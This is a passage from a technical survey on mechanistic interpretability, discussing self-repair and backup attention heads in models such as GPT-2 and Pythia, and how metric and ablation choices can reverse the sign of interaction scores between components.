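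These results also weakened an explanation Wang and colleagues offered for backup heads. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might teach it to keep backups. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and compensated anyway, so dropout can't be necessary, although it may still contribute in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda extended the test to individual heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They resample-ablated the heads on ordinary text from The Pile, a training dataset, using a million tokens for most of the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up as a drop in the final logit. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

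Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so the ablation improved the prediction. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some self-repair. That model runs the attention and MLP blocks in each layer in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after those heads.

To estimate how much LayerNorm contributes, Rushing and Nanda took the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. They divided the repair due to LayerNorm by the head's direct effect, limited each value to between 0 and 100%, and got an average of around 30% across many layers. Elsewhere they describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example above, 30% of the direct effect would be 0.15, half of the repair, while 30% of the repair would be only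 0.09. They warn that the number is a rough indication, so it supports only the conclusion that LayerNorm accounts for a substantial share of the repair.

Another part of the repair comes from individual MLP neurons that erase less after an ablation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for head 30.8 replaced at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons compensated varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

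Self-repair doesn't by itself imply that two ablated heads interact. Let di and dj be the direct effects lost by ablating i and j, and let ri, rj and rij be the amounts that the rest of the network restores after each single ablation and after the joint one. The single damages are di − ri and dj − rj, and the joint damage is di + dj − rij. Subtracting gives

excess damage = ri + rj − rij

If the network always restored 70% of whatever was lost, rij would equal ri + rj and the excess damage would be zero. Two heads with a direct effect of 1 each would do 0.3 of damage separately and 0.6 together, so they would not interact even though the network repaired most of the loss. The excess damage becomes positive when the capacity for repair runs out. If the network could restore no more than 0.7 in total, ablating both heads would do 1.3 of damage, and the excess damage would be 0.7.

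*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes experiments that removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one by one from Pythia-410M. As the removals went on, backup heads contributed more. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of words that other heads are already promoting, compensated by gradually suppressing less. By the tenth removal they had almost no suppression left to release, so they could hardly compensate for further losses.

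A second experiment in the paper shows that these two groups respond to different signals. It removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the input of selected later heads, rather than ablating the retrieval heads completely. The copy-suppression heads still responded, presumably because they read the retrieval heads directly. The backup heads contributed the same as before or slightly less, so their response to full ablation must depend on something else, such as a component between the retrieval heads and the backup heads. This means a backup head's interaction score with another head doesn't show that it reads that head directly.

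*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions the idea of self-repair more directly. Most earlier studies removed something and then looked for components that compensated. This one varies the strength of a signal and measures how the effects of other components change with it. It finds that some components already oppose the signal in the intact model. On IOI, all seven heads that follow its predicted relationship are "counterweights" that push against the signal, and they push less when the signal is weakened. On this account, much of what looks like repair is a reduction in existing opposition. The result doesn't exclude true backups elsewhere in the circuit, because the seven heads are only those that the method could reach and that fitted its rule.

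Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative explanation for backups. Perhaps each layer adjusts the current prediction to improve it, and several heads can make the same adjustment. The first head to act would leave a signal that the adjustment has been made, which keeps the others inactive. In support, they report that the IOI backup heads copy names on other kinds of text, and that these heads start doing so on IOI sentences when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. If this is right, "backup" describes what a head does on certain prompts rather than a permanent role. The explanation is incomplete, because Previous Token and Induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way.

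### Which IOI heads are backups

Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements show how well the label fits each of the eight Backup Name Movers. The table compares the damage from ablating each head when the three Name Movers are intact with the damage when all three are ablated.

| Backup head | Damage, Name Movers intact | Damage, Name Movers ablated | Excess damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |
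| 10.2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 11.9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.10 | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |

Head 10.2 best fits the description of a backup, and 10.6 and 11.9 show the same pattern more weakly. Head 11.2 changes most, but it starts out harmful, so part of its change is that it stops being harmful. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 barely interact with the Name Movers.

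The order of the layers explains part of this. The Name Movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and a head can't read the output of another head in its own layer or a later one. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 therefore write the same output whether or not the Name Movers are ablated. Any growth in their effect must come from later components or from LayerNorm.

These small changes are compatible with the results of Gong and colleagues, who could identify the eight backups by how much their effects grew after the Name Movers were ablated. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time when heads were ranked by growth, but only 60% of the time, little better than guessing, when they were ranked by single ablations in the intact model. A head can rank high with very little growth if most other heads have none, so the eight backups stand out as a group even though the table shows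 that only some of them change much.

The same analysis found both signs among the early MLP blocks of a different circuit, the one GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a plausible later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien described this circuit in 2023 and presented these blocks as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 doesn't rely on MLP 1. A pure chain would give a positive interaction score for every linked pair. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive scores between MLP 0 and each of the next three blocks, but negative scores between MLP 2 and both MLP 1 (−0.216) and MLP 3 (−0.134).

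Ablating MLP 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate drops, so MLP 2 partly compensates for the loss of MLP 1. MLP 2 also partly compensates for the loss of MLP 3, although MLP 3 is supposed to depend on MLP 2. Evidently, a chain and an overlap can connect the same two components, and the score gives only their net effect. The score of +0.039 for MLP 1 and MLP 3 could therefore mean a weak chain or a stronger one that an overlap mostly cancels.

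### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Heimersheim and Nanda compare serial dependence to an AND gate and backup to an OR gate. Chen and colleagues build on this to classify edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another. They add a third type, the ADDER gate, where each input adds its own amount.

The edges are sorted by comparing two kinds of experiment. Noising is resample ablation with activations from a corrupted prompt. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores activations from the original. For a gate with inputs i and j, noising i measures v(ij) − v(j) and denoising i measures v(i) − v(0). Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives the interaction score.

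| Gate | Effect of noising one input | Effect of denoising one input | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | large | none | positive |
| OR | none | large | negative |
| ADDER | large | large | zero |

Noising therefore finds complete AND gates but misses OR gates, and denoising does the reverse. Both find complete ADDER gates. Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising. Some remove unimportant edges one at a time. At an OR gate, such a method discards whichever input it tests first, because the second still works, and then keeps the second as essential, so the circuit it reports depends on the search order. Methods that score every edge with all the others intact miss both inputs.

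Chen and colleagues ran both noising and denoising experiments and labeled an edge AND if it appeared only in the noising circuit, OR if it appeared only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appeared in both. They checked the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two edges changed the output about as much as removing one at AND gates, but much more than removing one at ADDER gates. Removing one edge had little effect at OR gates. The OR result was expected, because those edges were already absent from the noising circuit, but the comparisons of one edge with two do test the other labels.

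The gates also fit the heads' functions. AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions. For instance, Induction heads take input from both Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always share a function, as when several Induction heads feed one S-Inhibition head. This is compatible with the serial dependence between Induction and S-Inhibition heads, because the OR gate describes how the Induction heads relate to each other, not how they relate to the S-Inhibition head they feed.

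The number of gates of each type that the method finds is weaker evidence about the model. If the noising circuit contains more edges than the denoising circuit, some ADDER edges are mislabeled AND, and if it contains fewer, some edges are mislabeled OR. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by giving both circuits the same number of edges, but an edge near the cut-off can still change type. The proportions also depend on the search method. In the same model, one method found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while two others found far fewer OR edges.

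Real components rarely match the ideal gates. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that backup is lossy, citing the 70% figure from the Hydra study. If a component contributes 1 and its backup can replace only 0.7 of that, the interaction score is −0.7 instead of −1. The classification also has no gate for inhibition, so an inhibitory pair can look like parts of two different gates. Suppose i writes the answer and j erases it. Noising j changes the output and denoising j alone does not, so j's edge gets the AND label. The reverse is true of i, so its edge gets the OR label.

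Denoising also leaves the whole rest of the model corrupted, not just one partner, so the method compares each edge with everything else at once and can hide interactions with particular components. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures for whole heads, head 8.6 contributes 1.21 under noising and −0.02 under denoising, close to a perfect AND. Name Mover 9.9 contributes far more under denoising and is mostly OR. Head 11.2 contributes −0.36 in both cases, so it would count as an ADDER with no interaction, although ablating the three Name Movers turns it from harmful to helpful.

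## How the output metric changes the sign

To compute an interaction score, a researcher reduces the model's output to one number per run, usually the logit difference, the probability of the right answer, its logarithm, accuracy, or the KL divergence from the intact model's output. The choice of metric matters more for interactions than for single ablations. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference between two names, it also makes the right name less probable relative to the wrong one, and the metrics differ only in the size of the drop. An interaction score compares one drop with another, so changing the metric can reverse the score's sign.

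### One additive pair on several metrics

Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", regardless of what the other head does. The logit difference is 0 with neither head, 2 with either one and 4 with both, so the interaction score is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0.

If only these two names are possible, the probability of "Mary" is 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is the logit difference. The four runs then give 0.500, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982. The score is 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.500 = −0.28, so the heads look like substitutes on this metric.

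If the rest of the model instead favours "John" by 4 and the heads still add 2 each, the logit differences are −4, −2, −2 and 0. The score in logits is still zero. The probabilities are 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.500, which give a score of +0.28, so the same two heads now look like complements.

The curve that turns logit differences into probabilities is S-shaped, steepest at 50% and flat towards both ends. Starting from 50%, the first head raises the probability by 38 points and the second by only 10, while starting from 2%, the first raises it by 10 and the second by 38. Heimersheim and Nanda note that even for a single component, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

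Log probability behaves differently because, at every point on its curve, each further unit of logit difference raises it by less than the last. Two helpful heads that add in logits therefore always get a negative score, which here is −0.46 in both ranges. Training loss is minus the log probability, so a researcher who measures damage as a rise in loss gets an excess damage of +0.46 from these heads and may conclude that they back each other up. When the logit difference is very negative, log probability is almost a straight line, so the score between −8 and −4 is only −0.01.

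The table also includes the odds (the probability of "Mary" divided by that of "John") and, in the last column, a second pair of heads. Each column lists the logit differences with neither head, with each alone, and with both.

| Metric | 0, 2, 2, 4 | −4, −2, −2, 0 | 0, 1.5, 1.5, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Probability | −0.28 | +0.28 | −0.15 |
| Log probability | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.31 |
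| Odds | +40.8 | +0.75 | +46.6 |

The second pair are complements in logits, since each component contributes 1.5 alone and 2.5 when the other is intact. The interaction has the opposite sign when measured in probability or log probability.

GPT-2 small's mean logit difference on IOI sentences is 3.56, which corresponds to a two-way probability of 0.972. Ablating a head that contributes 1 logit would lower the probability to 0.928, and also ablating an unrelated head that contributes the same amount would lower it to 0.826. The joint drop is 1.65 times the sum of the single drops, although the heads don't interact in logits. Gong and colleagues found a ratio of 1.9 for the Name Movers and their backups. They measured the logit difference, so the probability curve can't explain their result, but the same ratio in probabilities would be weak evidence of backup because it is not much larger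 than 1.65.

### Accuracy and other thresholds

Accuracy makes the problem worse because it changes only when the model crosses a threshold. In the example of two heads that add 2 each, suppose an answer counts as right when the logit difference is above zero. On a prompt where the rest of the model contributes −1, the logit difference is −1 with neither head, 1 with either head alone and 3 with both. Either head is enough for a right answer, so the score is −1, as in an OR gate. On a prompt where the rest contributes −3, the corresponding logit differences are −3, −1 and 1. The model needs both heads to answer correctly, so the score is +1, as in an AND gate. If the rest contributes +1 or −5, ablating the heads doesn't change whether the answer is right, and the score is zero.

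As long as restoring a head never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the interaction score in accuracy, averaged over prompts, is the share of prompts for which the model needs both heads to answer correctly minus the share for which it needs just one and either will do. A dataset with 30% of each has a score of zero. The score is useful for working out how many correct answers the model would lose if both heads were deleted. But it depends on how difficult the prompts are for the rest of the model, so it is weak evidence of how the heads work together.

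Heimersheim and Nanda warn that threshold metrics can make a substantial contributor look unimportant, or attribute the whole effect to whichever component moves the answer past the threshold. They prefer continuous metrics for exploring a model and reserve accuracy for confirming that a circuit can do the task. In their example, they restore GPT-2 medium's activations on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The rank of the right answer changes abruptly around layer 15 and is insensitive elsewhere. Its probability jumps around layer 17 and then levels off. The logit difference also shows changes that don't appear in the other two metrics.

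### Signs that no metric can reverse

Psychologists have discussed the same problem for decades. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment in which people in two conditions recall something after 5 or 20 seconds. The probability of a correct answer drops more over that interval in the second condition, so forgetting seems to be faster there. But this probability is a proxy for the quality of the stored information, which is unobserved, and the curve linking the two is unknown. Loftus drew four possible rising curves. With two, quality also drops more in the second condition. With another, it drops equally in both, and with the last, it drops more in the first.

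An interaction that some increasing transformation of the scale could undo is called "removable" by Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012), and one that no such transformation could undo is "nonremovable". For four runs, a short test separates them. Write v11 for the score with both components intact, v10 and v01 for the scores with one intact, and v00 for the score with neither. If g is any increasing transformation, the new interaction score is

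g(v11) + g(v00) − g(v10) − g(v01)

Pair the larger of the two added terms with the larger of the two subtracted ones, and the smaller with the smaller:

[g(larger of v11, v00) − g(larger of v10, v01)] + [g(smaller of v11, v00) − g(smaller of v10, v01)]

If the larger of v11 and v00 is at least the larger of v10 and v01, and the smaller of v11 and v00 is at least the smaller of v10 and v01, then neither bracket can be negative for any increasing g, so the score can't be negative either. If either comparison fails, some increasing metric makes the score negative, such as one that is almost flat except for a steep rise between the two values that are in the wrong order. Accuracy behaves this way at its threshold. Reversing both comparisons gives the test for a score that is never positive.

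| Pair | v11, v00 | v10, v01 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact AND | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | never negative |
| Exact OR | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | never positive |
| Leaky AND | 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 | sign depends on the metric |
| Partial backup | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.9 | sign depends on the metric |
| One component helps alone but harms beside the other | 2, 0 | 1, 3 | never positive |

In the exact AND, a component alone achieves nothing, so v10 and v01 are no higher than v00. In the exact OR, a second component adds nothing, so v11 is no higher than v10 and v01. Real components usually have graded effects. If each component helps whether or not the other is intact, v11 is higher than both v10 and v01, and v00 is lower than both, so the pair fails both versions of the test.

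The sign is fixed only if at least one component's contribution changes direction, or is zero in one of the two states of its partner. In *Buy three but get only two*, Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) give the easily applied rule that the interaction must not be the smallest of the three effects in the experiment. With two components, each has one contribution when its partner is intact and another when its partner is ablated. The sign is fixed if, for at least one component, the interaction score is at least as large in absolute value as the sum of these two contributions.

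Head 11.2 in the IOI circuit passes this test. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, it contributes −0.36 to the logit difference with the Name Movers intact and +0.24 with them ablated. These sum to −0.12, which is much smaller in magnitude than the interaction score of −0.60. Head 10.2, the clearest backup head in the same data, fails. It contributes 0.05 with the Name Movers intact and 0.31 with them ablated, and the sum of 0.36 is larger in magnitude than its score of −0.26. The Name Movers' own contributions don't make it pass if they are also positive in both states, which seems likely.

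Failing means that the claim that 10.2 is a backup depends on the metric, not that it is false. A reader can then ask how unusual a metric would have to be to overturn the claim. For 10.2, it would have to be about six times as steep where the head contributes 0.05 as where it contributes 0.31. The sign is much less secure for the pair with logit differences of 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 4. Its gains are 1.5 and 2.5, so a metric reverses the sign if it is on average at least 1.7 times as steep over the lower gain as over the upper one. Probability easily meets that condition.

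The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, and only to metrics that rise and fall together. If every prompt passes in the same direction, so does the average on any scale. But the figures for head 11.2 are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts, and the average of the probabilities isn't a function of the average logit difference, so its sign could still differ. Nor is the full probability of "Mary" a function of the logit difference, because it also depends on words such as "the". (Noise in the scores complicates the test further.)

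### Knowing the shape of the metric

A researcher who knows the rough shape of the metric's curve can draw stronger conclusions. Loftus analyzed several families of curves, and his result for curves that flatten as they rise applies directly to log probability. If both components help in all contexts and the interaction score in log probability is positive or zero, the score in two-way logit difference must be positive, because converting log probability back to logit difference stretches gains at the high end more than gains at the low end. If the score in log probability is negative, the score in logit difference could be positive, negative or zero.

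The two-way probability curve bends upward below 50% and downward above it, so whether a score's sign in probability carries over to logits depends on where the runs fall. When all four probabilities are above 50%, a positive score in probability implies a positive one in logits. When all four are below 50%, a negative score in probability implies a negative one in logits. A pair that is purely additive in logits can produce a negative score in probability above 50% or a positive one below it.

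Testing components at more than two strengths can also reveal interactions that no increasing transformation of the scores would remove. Suppose a researcher runs one head at strengths p, q and r, and the other at a, b and c. If some increasing transformation makes their contributions add, then whenever the run (r, b) scores at least as high as (q, c), and (q, a) at least as high as (p, b), (r, a) must score at least as high as (p, c), because b and q cancel when the two inequalities are added. Loftus gives an invented table where the first two comparisons hold, with 0.70 above 0.65 and 0.45 above 0.35, but the third fails, with 0.50 below 0.55. No increasing transformation can make that table additive, even though no effect in it changes direction. Such a failure would show that two heads with graded effects interact, but not whether they are complements or substitutes.

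### Saturation in the metric and in the model

Exact AND and OR patterns pass the invariance test, but a ceiling or floor can produce similar patterns. Suppose two heads contribute additively to the logit difference, each adding 8. If the logit difference starts at 0, the probabilities with neither head, only the first, only the second and both are 0.5000, 0.9997, 0.9997 and 1.0000. Rounded to two places, these form an exact OR with a score of −0.50. If the logit difference starts at −16, the same heads produce an almost exact AND with a score of +0.50.

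Garcia-Marques and colleagues therefore advise caution when an interaction passes only because one effect appears to be zero. A zero effect may mean that the component does nothing there, or that the measurement can't detect what it does. A contribution that reverses direction is stronger evidence, because a ceiling can shrink an effect but can't reverse it.

The logit difference removes saturation that comes from converting logits into probabilities, but not saturation inside the model. Garcia-Marques and colleagues give an example from outside neural networks, about people training for a 5 km race. Runners who register late and run alone train twice a week. Running with a friend adds one training run a week and registering early adds two, so the effects on training are additive, but extra training brings diminishing returns.

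| | Training runs per week | Race time |
|---|---|---|
| Late registration, alone | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Late registration, with a friend | 3 | 25 minutes |
| Early registration, alone | 4 | 23 minutes |
| Early registration, with a friend | 5 | 22 minutes |

A friend saves late registrants 5 minutes and early registrants only 1. This interaction in race times is real and not a timing error, but it arises in how training affects speed. It doesn't mean that friends have less influence on how often early registrants train.

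A later neuron with a flat region can have the same effect here as training. This happened with the duplicate heads in Chen and colleagues' toy transformer. To find out whether two heads' signals add before they reach such a neuron, a researcher has to measure its input. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using internal quantities as metrics in some cases, such as a Name Mover's attention to "Mary".

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, trace negative interactions to role redundancy and output saturation. They mostly study input features rather than ablated components, but use the same four-term formula. In their redundancy example, the output is the maximum of the players' contributions. One player contributes 1 and another 4, so together they achieve 4, and the interaction score is 4 − 1 − 4 + 0 = −1. For saturation, they put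 a plain sum x through the S-shaped curve 10/(1 + e^−x), with one player adding 7 to x and another adding 6. The players don't interact in x, but their interaction score in the output is −4.96.

The invariance test distinguishes the two examples. In the maximum, the weaker player adds nothing to the stronger one, so the score can't be positive on any increasing scale. In the saturated sum, each player always adds at least a little, and converting the output back to x removes the interaction. This works only because we know the formula and have exact outputs. Rounded to two significant figures, the outputs are 10, 10, 10 and 5, and the saturated sum is indistinguishable from an OR.

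Chang and colleagues focus mainly on assigning credit. In that example, the Shapley value, which averages a player's contributions over all orders of joining, credits the player worth 7 with 2.51. A player who adds only 2 to a separate, less saturated sum gets 3.73. They propose discarding negative interactions before averaging, which raises the two credits to 4.99 and 3.81. This ranks the player worth 7 higher, as expected, but it discards negative interactions whether they come from redundancy or saturation. If the saturation comes only from the output metric, choosing a different metric addresses the cause, and any negative scores that remain still need explaining.

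### What KL divergence measures

A more basic problem with KL divergence from the intact output is that it isn't an increasing function of task performance, so the invariance test doesn't apply. The same problem came up earlier in Jain and colleagues' work on sycophancy. For small effects, we can use a short calculation to work out what excess damage in KL measures.

Let δi and δj be the changes that the two ablations make to the model's logits, each a vector with one entry per word in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when nothing changes and can't go below zero, so its first non-zero term is quadratic:

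KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

Here F is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, and p is the vector of intact probabilities. The product δᵀFδ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its intact probability. If every logit changes by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and the variance is zero.

If the ablations don't interact in the logits, the joint change is δi + δj. Subtracting the single damages from the joint damage leaves

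½(δi + δj)ᵀF(δi + δj) − ½δiᵀFδi − ½δjᵀFδj = δiᵀFδj

This is the covariance of the two sets of logit changes. It is positive when the ablations push the output in the same direction, negative when they push in opposite directions, and zero when their effects are unrelated. It doesn't depend on whether either component can perform the other's function.

With only two names and an intact logit difference of 2, an ablation that lowers the difference by 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.0022. Two such ablations together give 0.0093, so the excess damage is +0.0049. If one ablation lowers the difference by 0.2 and the other raises it by 0.2, the joint divergence is zero and the excess damage is −0.0042. Neither pair interacts in the logits. (The formula gives ±0.0042, and the discrepancy for the first pair comes from the larger joint change.)

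A real interaction changes the joint logits by a further ε, which adds (δi + δj)ᵀFε + ½εᵀFε to the excess damage. Often ε is proportional to the product of the two single effects, as when one head gates another. Halving both effects then divides the alignment term by four and these extra terms by at least eight, so alignment increasingly determines the sign as the effects get smaller.

KL divergence is still useful for checking whether a circuit reproduces a model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit with only half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the model's full performance. KL divergence exposes the omission because it penalises any departure from the original output, including an improvement. To measure an interaction across the whole output, a researcher can apply the four-run formula to each logit. The resulting ε values show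 which words the interaction favours, which a single divergence can't show.

### The case for logit difference

Unlike the other metrics, logit difference comes with an architectural reason to expect a score of zero from components that don't interact. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and the logit difference is a weighted sum of the stream's entries, apart from the effect of the final LayerNorm. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. This raises the logit difference by 1 whatever the other components do, but its effect on probability depends on all of them.

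A single logit is also built up by addition, but its zero point is arbitrary, because adding 1 to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. If two components interact only by shifting all the logits equally, the interaction score for the "Mary" logit will be non-zero even though the interaction doesn't affect the model's predictions.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of metric could change which parts of a model seemed important. They ran GPT-2 XL on factual prompts with the subject changed, such as "The Colosseum is in" instead of "The Eiffel Tower is in", and restored MLP activations from the original prompts. Measured by probability, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens. Measured by logit difference, the ratio was 1.22. When they corrupted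 the subject with random noise instead of another name, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability, but the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

One of the harmful heads in the IOI circuit also went undetected when effects were measured in probability. In the corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was within the cut-off for ordinary variation. With a stronger corruption that left the name a probability of 0.0005, neither Negative Name Mover could be detected using probability, but both could using logit difference. Because probability cannot fall below zero, any interaction involving these heads would also shrink towards zero when measured this way.

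Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once and compared the peak effect with the sum of the single-layer effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. A joint effect above the sum suggests complements, but these figures measure probability, and layers whose effects add in logits produce the same pattern when the right answer starts out improbable. They also report that the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher across their metrics and corruption methods, so the metric probably doesn't explain the whole excess, though how much it explains is unclear.

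The case for logit difference is weaker for heads further from the output. A head in the last layer has only its own layer's MLP and the final LayerNorm between it and the logits. A head in the first layer has nearly the whole network between it and the logits, including many non-linear attention and activation functions. Its output is still added to the residual stream, but its effect on the logits need not add to the effects of other heads. A non-zero score then shows that the network combines the two heads' effects non-linearly somewhere before the logits, and LayerNorm alone can cause this.

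Logit difference can also increase when a change damages the model. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a corrupted model often strongly favours the wrong answer, so disrupting the model indiscriminately lowers that answer's logit and raises the difference. This can create an apparent interaction. Suppose a corrupted model gives "John" a logit of 12 and "Mary", the correct answer, a logit of 8. Restoring either of two components disrupts the heads that promote "John" and lowers its logit to 8, and restoring both has the same effect. The logit difference is −4 with neither component restored and 0 in the other three cases, so the interaction score is −4, an exact OR. The logit for "Mary" stays at 8 throughout because neither component carries any information about Mary.

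Checking the two logits separately would expose the problem. It would also show when a joint ablation preserves the gap between the names but makes the model switch to some other word. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since each takes very little compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most when the metrics give different results. If two metrics give an interaction different signs on a prompt where they are increasing functions of each other, the interaction is not sign-invariant.

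### What should count as no interaction

Every interaction score assumes a null model, a rule for what two components would do together if they didn't interact. The four-run formula assumes that their effects add on the chosen metric. Epidemiologists and geneticists have long disagreed about the equivalent choice in their own fields, and the epidemiologists' options are nearly the same as those in interpretability when the metric compares two names. The logit difference is then the logarithm of the odds of one name against the other, so an interaction score in logits is the logarithm of what epidemiologists call multiplicative interaction in odds ratios, and a score in probability is what they call additive interaction.

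VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, compare the two scales using data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. On the probability scale, the interaction is 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.11 = +2.99 percentage points. On the log-odds scale, it is ln(0.80) = −0.22, because the odds ratio for both exposures together is 0.80 times the product of the odds ratios for each alone. The signs differ because all four risks lie at the low end of the probability curve, where even effects that are additive in log-odds produce a positive interaction in probability.

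They advise choosing the scale to suit the purpose and, in almost every case, reporting both additive and multiplicative results. Someone choosing whose homes to clear of asbestos first should use the additive scale. Exposure adds 35.5 cancer cases per thousand smokers and 5.6 per thousand non-smokers, so clearing smokers' homes prevents more cancer, although asbestos multiplies the risk more for non-smokers. Similarly, probability or accuracy is suitable for measuring how many right answers a network would lose if two components were deleted. Logit difference is better for studying how two heads combine their signals.

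VanderWeele and Knol also show that if both exposures have an effect, an interaction must exist on at least one scale, so finding one on a single scale confirms only that both exposures matter. They make an exception for the case Loftus identified, where an exposure helps one group and harms another. They suspect that researchers usually choose the scale for convenience. In a sample of 75 epidemiological studies, only one reported additive interaction, probably because standard software produces multiplicative interaction automatically. They prefer tables that give the risk in each of the four groups, and the equivalent for a pair of components is to publish all four scores.

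Geneticists have a similar problem with pairs of mutations. Suppose one mutation reduces a yeast strain's growth to 0.8 of normal, another reduces it to 0.5, and the double mutant grows at 0.4. Whether the mutations interact depends on how much growth we would expect from the double mutant if there were no interaction.

| Null model | Expected growth | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|
| Product: the effects multiply | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0 |
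| Additive: the losses add | 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3 | +0.1 |
| Min: the double mutant matches the weaker single mutant | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Mani, St.Onge and colleagues (2008), in *Defining genetic interaction*, compared these three definitions and a fourth, Log, all of which geneticists were using at the time. The definitions agree under some conditions, which had hidden how much the choice matters, but they can lead to quite different conclusions. Calling an interaction an "unexpected" result doesn't settle which definition to use because, as *A self-consistent probabilistic formulation for inference of interactions* points out, people can still disagree about what to expect.

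*The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (2025) offers two ways to choose a null model, based on work in yeast. It argues that a good null model should classify most pairs of mutations as non-interacting, and the Product rule does this better than Additive or Min on a large set of colony growth rates. It also looks for an explanation in models of how cells grow, so that the choice doesn't rest on fit alone.

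The residual stream provides a mechanistic argument of this kind for logit difference, at least for late components. The statistical criterion would also be easy to apply by scoring many random pairs of heads on each metric and checking which metric puts most scores near zero. However, random pairs of heads may not be comparable to random pairs of genes. Self-repair affects many heads in the later layers, and if it often cannot compensate when two of them are missing, most pairs of heads could interact. A metric chosen to make most scores vanish would then hide the effect the researcher set out to measure.

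## How the ablation baseline changes the sign

Three of the four runs in an interaction test contain at least one replacement value. Changing these values can reverse the sign of the interaction score even if the network, prompt and metric stay the same, because "ablated" means something different under each baseline.

### What each baseline leaves in place

Zero ablation removes a component's entire output, including any part that is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation removes only the output's deviation from its average, and resample ablation keeps whatever the component's outputs on the original and replacement prompts have in common.

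In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) describe a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program instead of trained. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses its connection to the input only to read each token's position. Positions are the same on every prompt, so resample-ablating this connection changes nothing, while zero-ablating it removes the positions and breaks the program.

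Every interaction score involving that connection is therefore zero under resample ablation, but under zero ablation the connection can be a complement of any other part the program needs. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. On IOI, they recommend zero ablation for researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for those who take that mechanism for granted. A head that makes names likely and a head that picks out "Mary" could be complements under zero ablation and show no interaction under mean ablation.

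Resample ablation also requires a choice of replacement prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda list several for the sentence about John, Mary and the milk.

| Names in the replacement prompt | What differs from "John and Mary … John" |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | which name is the answer, but not where it stands |
| John and Mary … Mary | which name is the answer and where it stands |
| John and Mary … Alice | whether any name repeats |
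| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all the names, and whether any repeats |

In the first replacement prompt, the repeated name is still the one that came first. An Induction head that registers only this position should write almost the same output on both prompts, so ablating it changes almost nothing, and its interaction score with an S-Inhibition head should be close to zero. The two heads would still form a chain, but ablating with this replacement prompt can't detect it.

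### A product with two baselines

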